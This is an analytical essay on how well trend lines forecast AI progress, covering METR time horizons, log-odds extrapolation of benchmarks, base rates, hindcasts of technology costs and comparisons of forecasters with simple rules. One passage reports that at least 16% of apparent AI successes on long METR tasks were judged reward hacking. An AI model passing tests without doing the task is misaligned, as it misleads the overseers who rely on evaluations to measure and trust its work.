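A forecaster in spring 2025 had some reason to expect faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, notes that METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling every three to five months since 2024. Over nine months, that range gives about 210 to 480 minutes, and the actual result was near the middle. But the evidence for the faster rate was six data points, compared with six years of data for the slower one. Neither relying on the longer record nor suspecting that growth had sped up was unreasonable.

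The rate of progress can also change after the forecast date. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a broad index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone who extended the earlier line for a year would have predicted only about half of the rise. No choice of window for fitting the line avoids this problem. A short window picks up a change of pace sooner but makes it easier to mistake noise for a change, so a careful forecaster might publish results for both a long and a short window. Choosing between them after the outcome is known would make the rule useless as a test of other forecasters.

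The exact wording of the question can matter as much as the window. METR's update log doesn't list Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 4 April 2025, so nobody relying on the log could have started the projection on the release date. Opus 4.5 came out in November, but METR didn't add it to the log until 19 December. If forecasters had been asked for the highest horizon METR had published by 30 November, the answer would have been 173 minutes, METR's value for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the original suite. Starting from 56 minutes on that suite, the 207-day line gives 143. The trend line looks quite good on that question but poor on the one about Opus 4.5, even though the two concern nearly the same week.

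### From one number to probabilities

Judging how surprising 320 minutes would be against a projection of 150 requires an estimate of the rule's typical error, which on a logarithmic scale is easiest to measure in doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, the probabilities are 11% for a horizon below 75 minutes, 39% for 75–150, 39% for 150–300 and 11% for above 300. METR measured 320 minutes, which was 1.10 doublings, or 1.37 standard deviations, above the projection. The chance of a result at least that high was about 9%.

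The table applies the same spread to METR's later estimates of the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Forecast for Opus 4.5 | Chance of 320 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 150 minutes | 9% |
| 196.5 days | 2019 to late 2025 | 157 minutes | 10% |
| 130.8 days | 2023 to late 2025 | 255 minutes | 34% |
| 88.6 days | 2024 to late 2025 | 508 minutes | 80% |

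Only the first row could have been a real forecast, though its 60-minute starting point comes from the expanded suite. Using METR's values for the original suite throughout changes the projection to 140 minutes and the outcome to 289 minutes, but the chance of a result that high is still about 9%.

The 0.8 is an assumption. To estimate it, the forecaster would apply the rule at a series of earlier dates, using only the data available at each one, and record how far each nine-month projection missed. METR's series is short for this, since the six years from 2019 to early 2025 contain only eight separate nine-month periods. A forecaster could borrow a spread from published tests of trend lines on other series, but would then have to assume that AI is about as predictable as those series.

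METR's own intervals give a rough estimate of the measurement error. They run from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If these are 95% intervals, they imply standard errors of about 0.54 and 0.44 doublings, or 0.69 for the difference between the two systems if the errors are independent. The standard error of the difference is probably lower, because both systems attempted many of the same tasks and their errors aren't fully independent. Still, measurement error could account for a large part of a 0.8 spread, even without any real change in the pace of progress.

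### The latest record or the fitted line

The projection from Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from the latest record, while the procedure described at the beginning reads the forecast off the fitted line. The two methods give the same answer only when the latest record lies on the line.

With a doubling time of 88.6 days, the starting point can change the forecast considerably. A line with that slope that reaches 320 minutes in November 2025 passes through only 38 minutes in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet measured 60. A forecast that starts from 60 assumes that the system's lead over the line will last and gives 508 minutes, while one that starts from 38 assumes that the lead was temporary and gives 320. METR's fitted line wouldn't have passed exactly through Opus 4.5, but the comparison explains how the forecast could be much too high even though METR estimated the slope from data that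 included Opus 4.5's result.

The better starting point depends on why the latest record is above the line. If a new training method has permanently raised performance, the record is better. The line is better if the gap comes from measurement luck, which won't carry over to the next system. Records are especially prone to luck because a system is more likely to set one when its measurement error is positive.

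The problem has grown in METR's later measurements. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the system had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and few remained that could limit the estimate from above. That range spans 3.7 doublings, so at a doubling time of 129 days, starting from the top of the interval instead of the bottom moves every projected date about 16 months earlier. METR's best estimate was about 12 hours, but it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded the publicly available tasks, which make up only about 15% of the suite.

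The slope of the line is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift all the points together without changing the slope. This favours forecasting from the fitted line, at least when the latest measurement is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but had no data to test this.

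In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors also complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

### Bringing the series up to date

METR corrected its horizons again on 3 March 2026. Its software had included a penalty that made the success curves slightly too flat, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak systems and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts Opus 4.6 at 12.0 hours after the correction, down from about 14.5.

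If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, its horizon would be 256 minutes, and the probability of a value at least that high under the 207-day trend line would have been about 17%. The correction makes the miss smaller, but the line was still too low.

The writer Dror Poleg, who charts the running record, puts the doubling time in METR's later data file at about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Metavert reports a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days for the second figure. A working month is 167 hours, 3.8 doublings above the 12 hours of Opus 4.6. Projected from there, the record would reach a month around June 2027 at the 129-day rate and in early 2028 at the 188-day rate. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in 2025 that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, and even the slower rate gives a date well within that period.

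Nobody could have checked those projections with the task suite that produced the data. METR warns that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the 129-day line rises from 12 hours to 16 in 54 days. Success on long tasks was also hard to verify. Metavert says reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate because of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a passing score without really doing the task.

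METR therefore needed harder tasks. In November 2026 it published an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The systems were weaker on work requiring judgement. They designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful. A forecast that began on the old task suite and resolves on the new one has to allow for the change, as the January 2026 revision showed.

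Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated METR horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI systems can complete. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extended trend would suggest. If he is right, METR's series can still be a good baseline for forecasting METR's next measurement, but it is the wrong series for forecasting how much work AI will do inside companies.

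### Percentages and log-odds

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which can't pass 100%, but a rising straight line fitted to percentages eventually will. Fitting the line to log-odds avoids this. The log-odds of a score p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −2.94 and 95% becomes +2.94. Going up from 5% in steps of one log-odds unit gives 13%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89% and 96%. A straight line in log-odds is therefore an S-curve in percentages, slow at the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again near the top.

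FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult math problems from Epoch AI, makes a good test because its best score rose quickly, from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026. Suppose a forecaster had only those two scores and wanted to predict the best score four months later, in September 2026.

The score rose by 43 percentage points in ten months, or 4.3 points a month. Extending that straight line by four months gives about 65%. In log-odds, the score rose from −2.94 to −0.08, or 0.286 a month, and extending that line by four months gives 1.07, or 74%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The log-odds forecast was closer, as expected when a score is passing through the middle of its range, but that line wouldn't have reached 97.6% until about June 2027.

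The two sets of scores aren't quite comparable because Epoch AI corrected the problem set between them and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. A faulty problem can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, so removing or repairing it can raise scores without any improvement in AI. If every system had failed all seven of the removed problems, the earlier scores would become 6% and 56%, and the log-odds projection would rise from 74% to 81%. Most of the projection's error would still be unexplained, although corrections to the remaining problems could account for more of it.

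Two points are too few because a straight line fits any two points exactly on any scale, so the data can't show which scale is right or whether progress is speeding up. Getting a few more or fewer problems right would also change the result. If the May score had been three problems higher or lower out of 50, the log-odds projection would have been 80% or 67%.

The biggest problem is that a line through two points fits them exactly, leaving no errors from which to estimate the spread. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.64 log-odds units above the projection. The chance of a score at least that high was 0.4% if the standard deviation was 1 unit, and 9% if it was 2 units. Both standard deviations are guesses, so how surprising the score looks depends on which one is assumed.

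Log-odds also become erratic near the ends of the scale. On a set of 43 problems, going from 41 correct to 42 adds 0.72 units, as much as two and a half months of progress on the earlier trend. It makes sense to stop using the trend line once only a few problems remain unsolved, or to forecast the number of unsolved problems directly.

### A benchmark with no history

A new benchmark has at most one score, so there is no trend to extend. A forecaster can instead use a base-rate rule built on how long earlier benchmarks took to reach a high score, such as 90%.

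Three benchmarks released in 2025 are natural candidates for calculating a base rate. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January, consists of expert-written questions on many academic subjects. ARC-AGI-2, released in March, has visual puzzles in which the system must work out a rule from a few examples. FrontierMath Tier 4 followed in July. No system had reached 90% on any of them within ten months of release, so the raw frequency is 0 out of 3. A rule that used this frequency as its forecast would give every new benchmark a 0% chance of reaching 90% within ten months, which is more confidence than three cases can justify.

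The standard remedy is Laplace's rule. If something happened in s of n cases, the rule puts the probability of it happening in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This follows from treating every possible underlying frequency as equally likely before seeing any cases, and it has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. Here, with no successes in three cases, it gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. If the new benchmark reaches 90% in time, the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 1.28, while a 0% forecast gets 2, the worst possible. In the more likely case that it doesn't, the 20% forecast scores 0.08, only slightly worse than the 0% forecast's perfect 0.

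For a question with several ranges, the same method adds one imaginary case to each range. With as many as 20 earlier benchmarks, as in the first section's example, this changes the base rates only slightly, from 15%, 40%, 30% and 15% to about 17%, 38%, 29% and 17%.

With only a few cases, the base rate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Suppose the question is now whether AI models will reach 90% on a new set of difficult written questions within 14 months. They did so on FrontierMath Tier 4 but not on Humanity's Last Exam. ARC-AGI-2 no longer counts because it consists of puzzles. A forecaster who thinks the new benchmark resembles Tier 4 might count only research mathematics, while a more cautious one might add two older tests that each took more than three years, MMLU (general academic knowledge, from 2020) and MATH (competition problems, from 2021).

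| Class of earlier benchmarks | Reached 90% within 14 months | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 only | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Those two, MMLU and MATH | 1 of 4 | 33% |

Each reference class is defensible, but the forecast in the first row is twice the forecast in the last. Including older benchmarks adds data, but that data comes from when AI systems were weaker. Tetlock's base rates had the same problem when the frequencies of political outcomes changed.

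The cases also provide less information than the same number of independent trials would. Laplace's rule treats them as independent, but the same few AI systems set the records on all of these benchmarks, and one strong new system can push several scores past 90% in the same month.

Freezing the data also matters for base rates. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, Humanity's Last Exam was six months old and ARC-AGI-2 was four months old, so neither could yet count as a success or a failure over 14 months. Counting them as failures would have made progress look too slow, while including young benchmarks only once they had passed 90% would have made it look too fast. The simplest fix is to use only benchmarks at least as old as the period in the question. Of the five discussed here, only MMLU and MATH would have qualified. With no successes in those two cases, the forecast would have been a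 25% chance that Tier 4 would reach 90% by September 2026.

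## How accurate have trend lines been for AI and other technologies?

Beating a trend line is only impressive if the trend line forecasts well. Researchers can test this by hindcasting, which means picking a past date, applying the rule to only the data available by then, and comparing its forecast with what happened. A good fit to the data used to draw the line is much weaker evidence, because a flexible enough curve will fit anything. Researchers have run only a few hindcasts for AI, mostly over a year or so, but they have run thousands on the costs of other technologies.

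### Tests on AI benchmarks

David Owen of Epoch AI ran an early test in 2024, on language models that are now several generations old. He extended the trend relating benchmark scores to the computation used in training, and checked how well it predicted the scores of models trained with ten times as much computation. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection. Scores on some tasks rise suddenly while others stall, and averaging smooths this out. Owen took the amount of computation as known, but forecasting a score for a particular date requires predicting that too.

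In early 2025, researchers tested six forecasting methods by hindcasting on 38 language models from a public leaderboard. Some methods predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or training computation. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating, and then converted it into a score. Elo ratings come from people's votes between pairs of answers by different models. The researchers then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast the scores of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools.

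For SWE-bench Verified, they predicted that the best agents would reach 87% by the beginning of 2026, and the actual figure was 80.9%. The forecast missed by 6.1 points and the no-change rule by 9.2, so the skill score is 1 − 6.1²/9.2², or 0.56. That is slightly better than the 0.40 for the median forecast of the 421 people in the survey described earlier. This is only one outcome, so it is weak evidence of how the method would do in general.

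An index that combines many benchmarks should be easier to extrapolate, for the same reason that Owen's combined score was. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method estimates the ability of every AI system and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, using a curve of this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

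C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose a is 1 and a system's ability is two units above the difficulty of one benchmark and two units below that of another. It should score 88% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. If its ability rises by one unit, those scores become 95% and 27%. The easier benchmark's score is now close to its maximum, but the harder one's can still rise substantially, so the index can keep rising after systems reach near-perfect scores on older tests.

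*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, explains how Epoch AI builds the index. The index covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work by AI agents. Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing scores zero, and takes each system's best result on each benchmark. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a different scale, on which the best systems had been gaining 0.55 units a year. Extending that line for three years gives a gain of 1.65 units by October 2028. The paper calls this extrapolation naive, partly because AI systems may speed up AI research. Nobody can score the forecast until 2028.

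Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so that rate predicts a best score of 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month. This isn't a clean hindcast, because the rate was estimated partly from the first four months of that period. Still, the trend held for the remaining eight or nine months, while scores on some individual benchmarks changed enormously.

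### How trend lines fail

The same method would have failed on the same index a little earlier. Epoch AI dates a change of slope to April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90% faster, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130, came out in June 2024, and GPT-5 followed almost 14 months later. At the old rate, GPT-5 would have scored 139, which is 11 points below its actual score.

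A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could hardly have corrected for this, because a few months of fast progress look much the same whether the trend has changed or one company has briefly done well. Epoch AI's estimate of the break used data from the following 20 months. People who forecast by judgement also have trouble with changes of pace. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster writes that predictions about software engineering made on 14 January 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

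Trend lines can be much less accurate on new benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, came out in March 2026, when the best score was 0.5%. In September, less than six months later, it was 62.7%. Both scores come from comparable harnesses (the software that connects an AI system to the test), so a better harness doesn't explain the increase.

ARC-AGI-3 had no trend to extend in March. If a forecaster had borrowed the rate of another difficult benchmark, such as FrontierMath Tier 4's 0.286 log-odds units a month, they would have predicted a rise from 0.5% to 2.7% in six months. The score actually rose 5.8 units, more than three times as fast. Scores near zero are also a poor starting point for a trend line, because 0.25% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point but by 1.4 log-odds units. A forecaster should therefore put a very wide range around any trend line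 for a new benchmark, or use a base rate.

Later in a benchmark's life, trend lines can mislead because scores reach a ceiling. A line fitted to log-odds never passes 100%, but it assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 10% of the problems have faulty answers, an AI system that solves all the sound ones gets 90%, but the line will go on to predict 95% and then 99%. Scores at the ceiling also no longer show which system is better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning that both o1 and o3 would probably ace. A flat line on such a test would wrongly suggest that AI had stopped improving.

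A measure can also stop working before it reaches any formal limit. METR's old task suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If one trend line predicts 20 hours and another 60, and METR can establish only that the horizon is at least 16, nobody can tell which forecast was closer. A question with a top range of "above 16 hours" can still be scored, but every forecast in that range then gets the same credit. This failure is easy to overlook because the trend line continues upwards and no measurement contradicts it.

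### Error ranges from older technologies

AI data can't yet show how often such failures occur. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complained that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and its human authors directed and checked the work.) Cost records for older technologies are much longer, some covering several decades.

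In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they started from every possible year and used only the previous six years of costs to forecast every later year in the data. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

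Their rule is a version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Applied to costs, it says that the cost of a technology falls by roughly the same percentage each year. The rule takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost and projects it from the latest value:

forecast log cost = latest log cost + average yearly change × years ahead

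Forecasts that started from the latest value were more accurate on average than those read off a fitted line, especially over short periods. This is probably because changes in cost tend to last, since a factory that has found a cheaper process will still have it next year. The result may not hold for AI records, which can depend more on luck in measurement.

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how large the errors should be. In the simplest version of their model, each year's change is the long-run average plus an unpredictable shock of typical size K. If the forecaster estimates the average from m yearly changes, the typical error after τ years is:

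typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast date. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, and it grows faster because even a small slope error puts the forecast further off every year. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Slope from 5 yearly changes | Slope from 16 yearly changes |
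|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The observed squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version of the model predicted, because the shocks aren't independent. One year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, a pattern called autocorrelation. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the observed errors well at nearly every distance up to 20 years ahead. They kept technologies whose trends changed abruptly, so the errors include those breaks.

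Their forecast for solar modules shows how much the allowance for autocorrelation matters. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt and had been falling by about 10% a year, with a typical yearly shock of about 15%. Extending the trend to 2030 gives a median forecast of about $0.15. With the allowance, the 95% range runs from about $0.02 to $1.20, and there is a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without it, the same formula puts that chance at only 1.3%. A fall in price is very likely either way, but quoting only the $0.15 median would convey far too much precision.

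The results probably make trend lines look somewhat more accurate than they are. Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster in the past wouldn't have known. For instance, they dropped nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than the rule predicted for forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, although there were fewer data at that range. On the other hand, some of the records didn't account for improvements in quality, and cleaner data might have made the forecasts more accurate.

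Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable, with a fitted relationship of K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in natural logarithms. METR's time horizons double every 207 days, which is a rate of 1.22 and gives a K of about 0.95, or 1.37 doublings a year. Using six years of data to project nine months ahead then gives a typical error of 1.26 doublings, compared with the 0.8 assumed in the previous section. With that larger error, the chance of a result as high as Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes rises from 9% to 19%.

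This estimate is rough because costs differ from time horizons, and because the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of only 0.84. But it gives some reason to think that 0.8 was too narrow and that the miss on Opus 4.5 was fairly ordinary.

### Energy experts against trend lines

The closest precedent for comparing AI forecasters with trend lines comes from energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of forecasts with costs in 2019. One set came from structured surveys of experts, and the other was generated with mechanical rules, as if made in various past years. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, the comparison covered nuclear power, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two types of electrolysis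 cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. All the forecasts were for ten years ahead or less.

The researchers used four models, each based on either Moore's law or Wright's law. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 10.6% every year, and a constant yearly fall is also what Moore's law predicts. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) calls these two laws the best statistical methods so far for forecasting global average costs, and notes that they give similar results because production has tended to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two laws had the same sign and similar size in the vast majority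 of cases, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

The models did better than the experts. Their medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to include it. (A well-calibrated forecaster's range should include the outcome 90% of the time.)

The result for the medians is weaker than it sounds. If the experts and the models were equally good and the technologies were independent, the models would beat the experts on at least five of the six technologies about 11% of the time by chance. But the technologies weren't independent, since the same policies and markets affected several of them. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* itself warns against concluding that models beat experts in all or most cases.

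The difference in the ranges is more convincing, because other evidence also suggests that experts are overconfident. Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for 2030 costs were generally narrower than the models'. Savage, Davis and colleagues wrote in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021) that reviews of past expert forecasts often found serious overconfidence. By 2019, solar power was already cheaper than the lowest 2030 cost that experts had given in 2009–10. So part of the models' advantage came from their wider ranges, much as cautious forecasts helped the simple rules in Tetlock's study.

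The experts' and the models' forecasts both underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than actual costs in 2019. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. Extending past trends can't predict such change, and most of the experts evidently didn't predict it either.

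This makes it hard to judge expertise from the models' greater accuracy. Lowering every model forecast by the same small percentage would have improved the median for five of the six technologies, with no knowledge of wind turbines or electrolysis required. In a period like that, a group of optimists could have forecast more accurately than both the experts and the trend lines. The same optimism would have made forecasts less accurate in other fields. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

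The energy studies also suggest a better use for experts. Trend lines need data, which new technologies lack. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues that asks experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it has to be customised for each site, then uses the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast costs will fall. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method's cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The experts were poor at predicting costs directly, but they could judge the features that help to predict them, which is the division of labour Dawes recommended.

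## Have forecasters of AI progress beaten simple rules?

Results so far from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) support the claim that skilled forecasters beat the public, but not the claim that they beat simple models. People who followed forecasting tournaments had good reason to expect skilled forecasters to beat simple models. Three months before the XPT began, technicalities (a pseudonym) and Yagudin (2022) reviewed studies from politics, health and other fields in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They were 99% confident that such forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models.

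### The tournament's two algorithms

From June to October 2022, 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. They worked in teams, could win prizes for well-argued explanations, and could change their forecasts until 31 October. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Some of these were about AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, and the rest were about nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

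Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the tournament's 169 forecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the 2025 results counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Someone probably swapped the numbers. The Institute's count is slightly more likely to be right, because 78 superforecasters answered a follow-up survey, and 78 out of 80 would be an unusually high response rate. The results below don't depend on which count is right.

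The Forecasting Research Institute found that a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant on accuracy, at about the 3rd percentile. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The Institute also scored two algorithms on the same questions, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts on each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would place the median forecast above roughly 84% of individuals if scores followed a bell curve. But the Institute found only weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

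Forecasters who fail to beat a rule may still have matched it, and with 38 questions on a handful of subjects, a real but modest advantage could easily go undetected. Some of the 169 participants probably beat both algorithms, through skill or luck.

Random error also puts individual forecasters at a disadvantage, whatever they know. Suppose a trend line misses the outcome by 10 points, and a forecaster who knows only the trend adds a random error that is typically another 10 points. The line's squared error is 100, while the forecaster's averages 200. Combining many such forecasts removes most of the random error, so the combined forecast ends up close to the line. The XPT results look rather like this, with individuals scoring worse than the trend line and the combined forecast scoring closer to it. Participants may therefore have had about as much information, collectively, as the trend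 line provides. But they could also have had more on some questions and less on others.

The Institute attributes this result to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Unlikely events especially favor a no-change rule over a short period. Suppose ten independent events each have a 2% chance of happening before the questions resolve. A perfectly informed forecaster gives each event 2%, while the rule gives each 0%. There is an 82% chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score and the forecaster a slightly worse one. If even one event happens, the forecaster does better. The rule therefore usually beats someone who knows the exact probabilities, and the forecaster's advantage takes many more questions, or many more years, to appear.

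### What pooling hides

That explanation doesn't fit the AI benchmarks, where scores rose faster than experts or superforecasters expected. A no-change rule would have forecast that scores would stay at their 2022 levels, so it must have missed by more than the forecasters did on any benchmark where they predicted a rise and the actual rise was larger. The rule's good overall result probably came from the other subjects.

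It is harder to tell whether the forecasters beat the trend line on AI, because the Institute's summary of the results doesn't give a separate comparison for the AI questions. The summary also leaves out how far back the trend algorithm looked, what scale it used and how it turned a single number into probabilities. These choices can change a forecast by a factor of three, as METR's time horizons showed. The XPT is good evidence that forecasters have trouble beating simple rules across a mixture of subjects, but it doesn't show that they failed to beat them on AI.

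Even an AI-only comparison might be weak evidence about specialists. On the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive, Hadshar counts 27 to 34 superforecasters but only 5 to 9 experts on AI. If similarly few specialists answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusual forecasters could have moved their median a long way.

AI Digest's smaller survey for 2025, which Epoch AI analysed, has enough published detail to show how pooling can reverse a result. It included five benchmarks and two questions about the wider world. The table compares the median forecasts with a no-change rule, which predicts that each quantity will stay at its starting value, using the values available after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The last column gives the share of the rule's squared error that the median forecast removed.

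| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.997 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.40 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.82 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.93 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.998 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.69 |
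| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −61 |

The forecasters beat the no-change rule on all five benchmarks and on revenue, sometimes by a huge margin. On public concern, they expected attention to AI to grow much more than it did, and their error was about eight times the no-change rule's. That one miss pulls the average of the seven skill scores down to about −8. Seen alone, that average would make the forecasters look hopeless. The Institute may not have averaged its scores this way, but the example shows why a pooled comparison with the no-change rule can't establish how well people forecast AI.

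The near-perfect scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath involve some luck. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer systems from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, the starting value came from OpenAI's test of o3, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, which had measured o3 at only 18.7%. Starting from 18.7% would make the no-change rule's error even larger.

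### Trend lines for the 2025 survey

Beating a forecast of no change is a weak test when nearly everyone knows that scores are rising. A trend line is a fairer comparison, but FrontierMath was only about a month old when o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Extending that rise in a straight line would take the score past 100% within four months. On a log-odds scale, which keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%, repeating the rise for three more months gives 99.9%. The actual score at the end of the year was 40.7%.

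The forecasters handled the jump much better than either trend line. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Forecasters raised their estimates by a sensible amount instead of assuming that a similar jump would come every month. This is a modest victory, since few people would have trusted a one-month trend, but no trend rule could have made the same adjustment with the available data.

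The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified by nearly as much as the hindcasting study described in the previous section. Some respondents expected a high score on the mechanical grounds that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, and many respondents neglected the trend. Of the few dozen who explained their forecasts, some said the tasks looked hard but didn't extrapolate from existing scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing results that revealed dangerous hacking skills. Specific information like this should help a forecaster beat a rule, but here it favored lower forecasts, which were less accurate.

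Revenue allows a clearer comparison because several respondents stated the rule they were using, which was growth of two to three times a year. The starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, so the line has to run for 16 months to reach the end of 2025:

forecast = $4.7 billion × (yearly growth factor)^(16/12)

The rule gives $11.8 billion if revenue doubles every year and $20.3 billion if it triples. The median forecast was $16 billion, about midway between the two. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, so the tripling rule was closer than the median forecast but still a third too low. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue grew about 4.8 times during 2025, which is more than anyone would ordinarily have predicted from the earlier growth rate.

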